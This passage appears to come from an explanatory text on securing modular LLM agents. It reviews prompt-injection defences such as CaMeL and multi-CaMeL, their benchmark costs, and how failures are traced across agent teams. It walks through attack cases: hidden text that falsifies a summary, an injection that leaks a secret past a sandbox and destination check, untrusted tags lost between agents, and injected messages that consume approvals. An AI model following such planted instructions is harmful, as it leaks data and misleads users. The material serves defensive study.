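AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks, with prompt injections planted in the material the agent reads. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL originally completed 77% of ordinary tasks on this benchmark, compared with 84% without a defence. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's original figure as 67%.

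Later tests found a larger drop in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. The researchers were promoting their own system, and the adaptation may have hurt CaMeL's performance. But Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that using CaMeL in every agent lowered the success rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models.

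One reason for the loss is that CaMeL's program is a fixed plan, which can't adapt to unexpected events. The planner also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results. CaMeL also needs more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a CaMeL-style agent that operates a computer from screenshots used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one.

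Separating the planner from the reader provides only part of the protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded with the policies off. None succeeded with them on, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tracks its data similarly but runs as a single ReAct loop, with no separate planner. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, so a developer may be able to get much of the protection without dividing the agent.

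#### What CaMeL can't prevent

An injection can still corrupt the reader's answer. If a user asks for a summary of a report, hidden text in the report can make the summary false, and no policy on sending email will catch this.

Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL trusts the user's own request, which may contain text the user copied from somewhere else. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program contacts a website once for every unpaid invoice, the website's owner can learn the number of unpaid invoices by counting the visits. Someone also has to write and update a policy for every tool. Willison warns that policies that often require approval can make users careless.

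*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses such defences mathematically, since benchmarks can't prove that every attack will fail. One of its proofs supports a rule for agents with a fixed plan: once the agent first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses access to every tool that an injection could use. The proof assumes that each injection triggers only one tool call. An agent that summarises emails can follow this rule, but one that replies to them can't, because it has to send the reply after reading the email.

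Dongol also shows why approval should cover an exact action. If a user approves use of the email tool rather than a particular message, an injected message can use up the approval before the intended one is sent. The wholesaler's approvals avoid this because each covers one exact payment.

#### Secure agents that are insecure together

Using CaMeL in each agent does not secure a team of agents. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, a coordinating agent obtained records from a second agent and put a summary into its request to a third. Text hidden in the records became part of that request, and the third agent treated it as an instruction from its user. Every agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the tag marking the text as untrusted was lost between agents.

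Such failures were rare in the larger test. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. All the attacks that still succeeded crossed a boundary between agents in this way.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels for their messages. One carries instructions, and the code keeps out anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries data, which keeps its tags and which the receiving planner can use only by name. This version lowered the task success rate on AssetOpsBench by only another 3.2 points on average. No attack succeeded against it in 949 attempts, but the true rate for each model could still be as high as about 0.4%, and these attacks were not designed to defeat multi-CaMeL.

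### Modules that see only part of a task

A module that receives only part of a task can't judge the purpose of the whole. A specialist that fills in payment forms, for example, can't tell a real bill from a fraudulent one if both produce the same form. People can also combine individually safe models to cause harm that none of them would cause alone. Refusals by individual modules are therefore a weak safeguard. Xu (2026) argues in *AI Agent Systems* that safety measures have to cover an agent's entire run, including the text it retrieves, its tools' results and its actions, not just its final response.

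Safety checks, like modules, can each cover only part of a task. Singh and Srinivasa tested an agent that had to send a status report to an approved service, while an injected instruction told it to include a secret in the report. One check approved the destination of each request. A sandbox blocked the agent's own network access, and a separate program delivered the approved requests. Each part worked as designed, but the secret reached the service because no part checked the report's contents.

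With the sandbox alone, no attack caused harm, but the agent completed only 12 of 24 harmless runs in the larger test. Delivering approved requests let the harmless reports through again, but it also leaked the secrets. Adding a content check stopped many of these leaks, but not all. In a much smaller test, a rule that allowed only one exact report blocked both attacks, but it also rejected harmless reports with slightly different formatting until the researchers loosened it. All of these tests used a single model and tasks the researchers wrote.

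Singh and Srinivasa measured harm by what the service received, because a check's log can record a block even when the information got out another way. The wholesaler can do the same by comparing its bank statement with the invoices it meant to pay, instead of relying on the payment gateway's log.

Checking the whole task requires the original request, the steps taken and their combined effect. The wholesaler can give each run a number and attach it to every message and tool call. Code can then add up what the run has paid, list what it has sent outside the company and compare both with the request. Sharing the full record conflicts with the advice to give each module as little information as possible, so it is best to give it only to one separate checker that has no tools. If the checker is a language model, it should receive structured records instead of the original emails, because an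 injection in an email could mislead it too.

These checks are available only to someone who can see the whole task. The company that supplies one of the models usually can't.

### Trusting and tracking every model

Every model in an agent comes from a supplier that the developer has to trust. HuggingGPT ranked candidate models by downloads, but popularity is not evidence of safety. It also chose models at run time, so a request could go to a model that the developer had never tested. A safer design lets the agent choose only from model versions that have passed the developer's tests.

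A model's name may not identify a fixed version. Singh and Srinivasa used a model called "gemma4:latest", a name that can refer to different parameters after an update. They therefore recorded a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's file, and checked it throughout 2,105 model calls. A matching digest shows that the file has not changed, though the original file may have been unsafe. For a hosted model, the wholesaler can't calculate a digest and has to rely on the provider's version names, so it should repeat its tests on a schedule even when nothing seems to have changed.

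The record for a specialist should include its base model, who fine-tuned it, the source of the training data and the tests it has passed. The findings on filtered training data suggest that it should also name the model that generated the examples. If that model later turns out to have a fault, the wholesaler can find every specialist trained on its examples.

#### Retesting after a replacement

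An agent with five models that each change twice a year has ten replacements to test annually. Retraining the order specialist also counts as a replacement, because training on even harmless examples can change which requests a model refuses.

The wholesaler should first test the new module alone, on ordinary inputs, harmful requests and emails with planted prompt injections. It should then test the whole agent, because another module may depend on the old version's behaviour. For example, if the old extractor left the delivery date blank when it was unclear and the new one fills in a guess, the matching code will stop flagging those invoices. Replaying recorded runs with the new module can reveal such changes before the agent handles real payments.

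The tests also have to be large enough to reveal rare failures. If a module handles 100 injected emails without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 1,000 emails and no failures, that limit falls to about 0.3%. Both figures apply only to attacks similar to those in the test.

### Which module caused the failure?

When a modular agent fails, the developer has to find out which module to repair. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that one agent's error can spread through later exchanges and hide the original cause.

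Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find the cause when a team of agents fails a task. They collected 184 failures from 127 teams. For each failure, three experts identified the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements.

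GPT-4o then tried three ways of finding the same errors. The figures are averages over teams designed by people and by software, with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half with the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

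GPT-4o could often identify the agent responsible for a failure, but its best method for finding the step that caused it was barely better than guessing. On the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), its accuracy at finding that step fell almost to zero. These models are now old, so newer ones may do better. But stronger reasoning alone didn't solve the problem in 2025, when DeepSeek R1 did worse than GPT-4o in three of four comparisons.

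The results were more useful in aggregate. All three methods identified the agent that made decisive errors most often in one well-known team, even though many of their individual results were wrong. A developer could use such a method to decide which module to improve first, but it is not reliable enough to explain a particular failed payment.

People can also disagree about what counts as the cause of a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failing step as the earliest point after which failure is inevitable. Suppose the wholesaler's extractor misreads an amount at step 2, the planner misses a chance to notice at step 4, and the gateway pays at step 6. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the extractor is responsible, because correcting its mistake would have made the task succeed. By the definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the failing step comes later, because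 the planner could still have caught the error. The wholesaler may want to repair both modules.

Structured messages let the wholesaler test a suspected cause directly. It can replace the extractor's output with the correct fields and rerun the remaining steps with the bank connection switched off. If the agent now proposes the right payment, the extractor's mistake was decisive. Because models can give different answers to the same input, the wholesaler should repeat the run several times with the original fields and several times with the corrected ones.

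This test would not have explained the supplier fraud, in which every module did its job.
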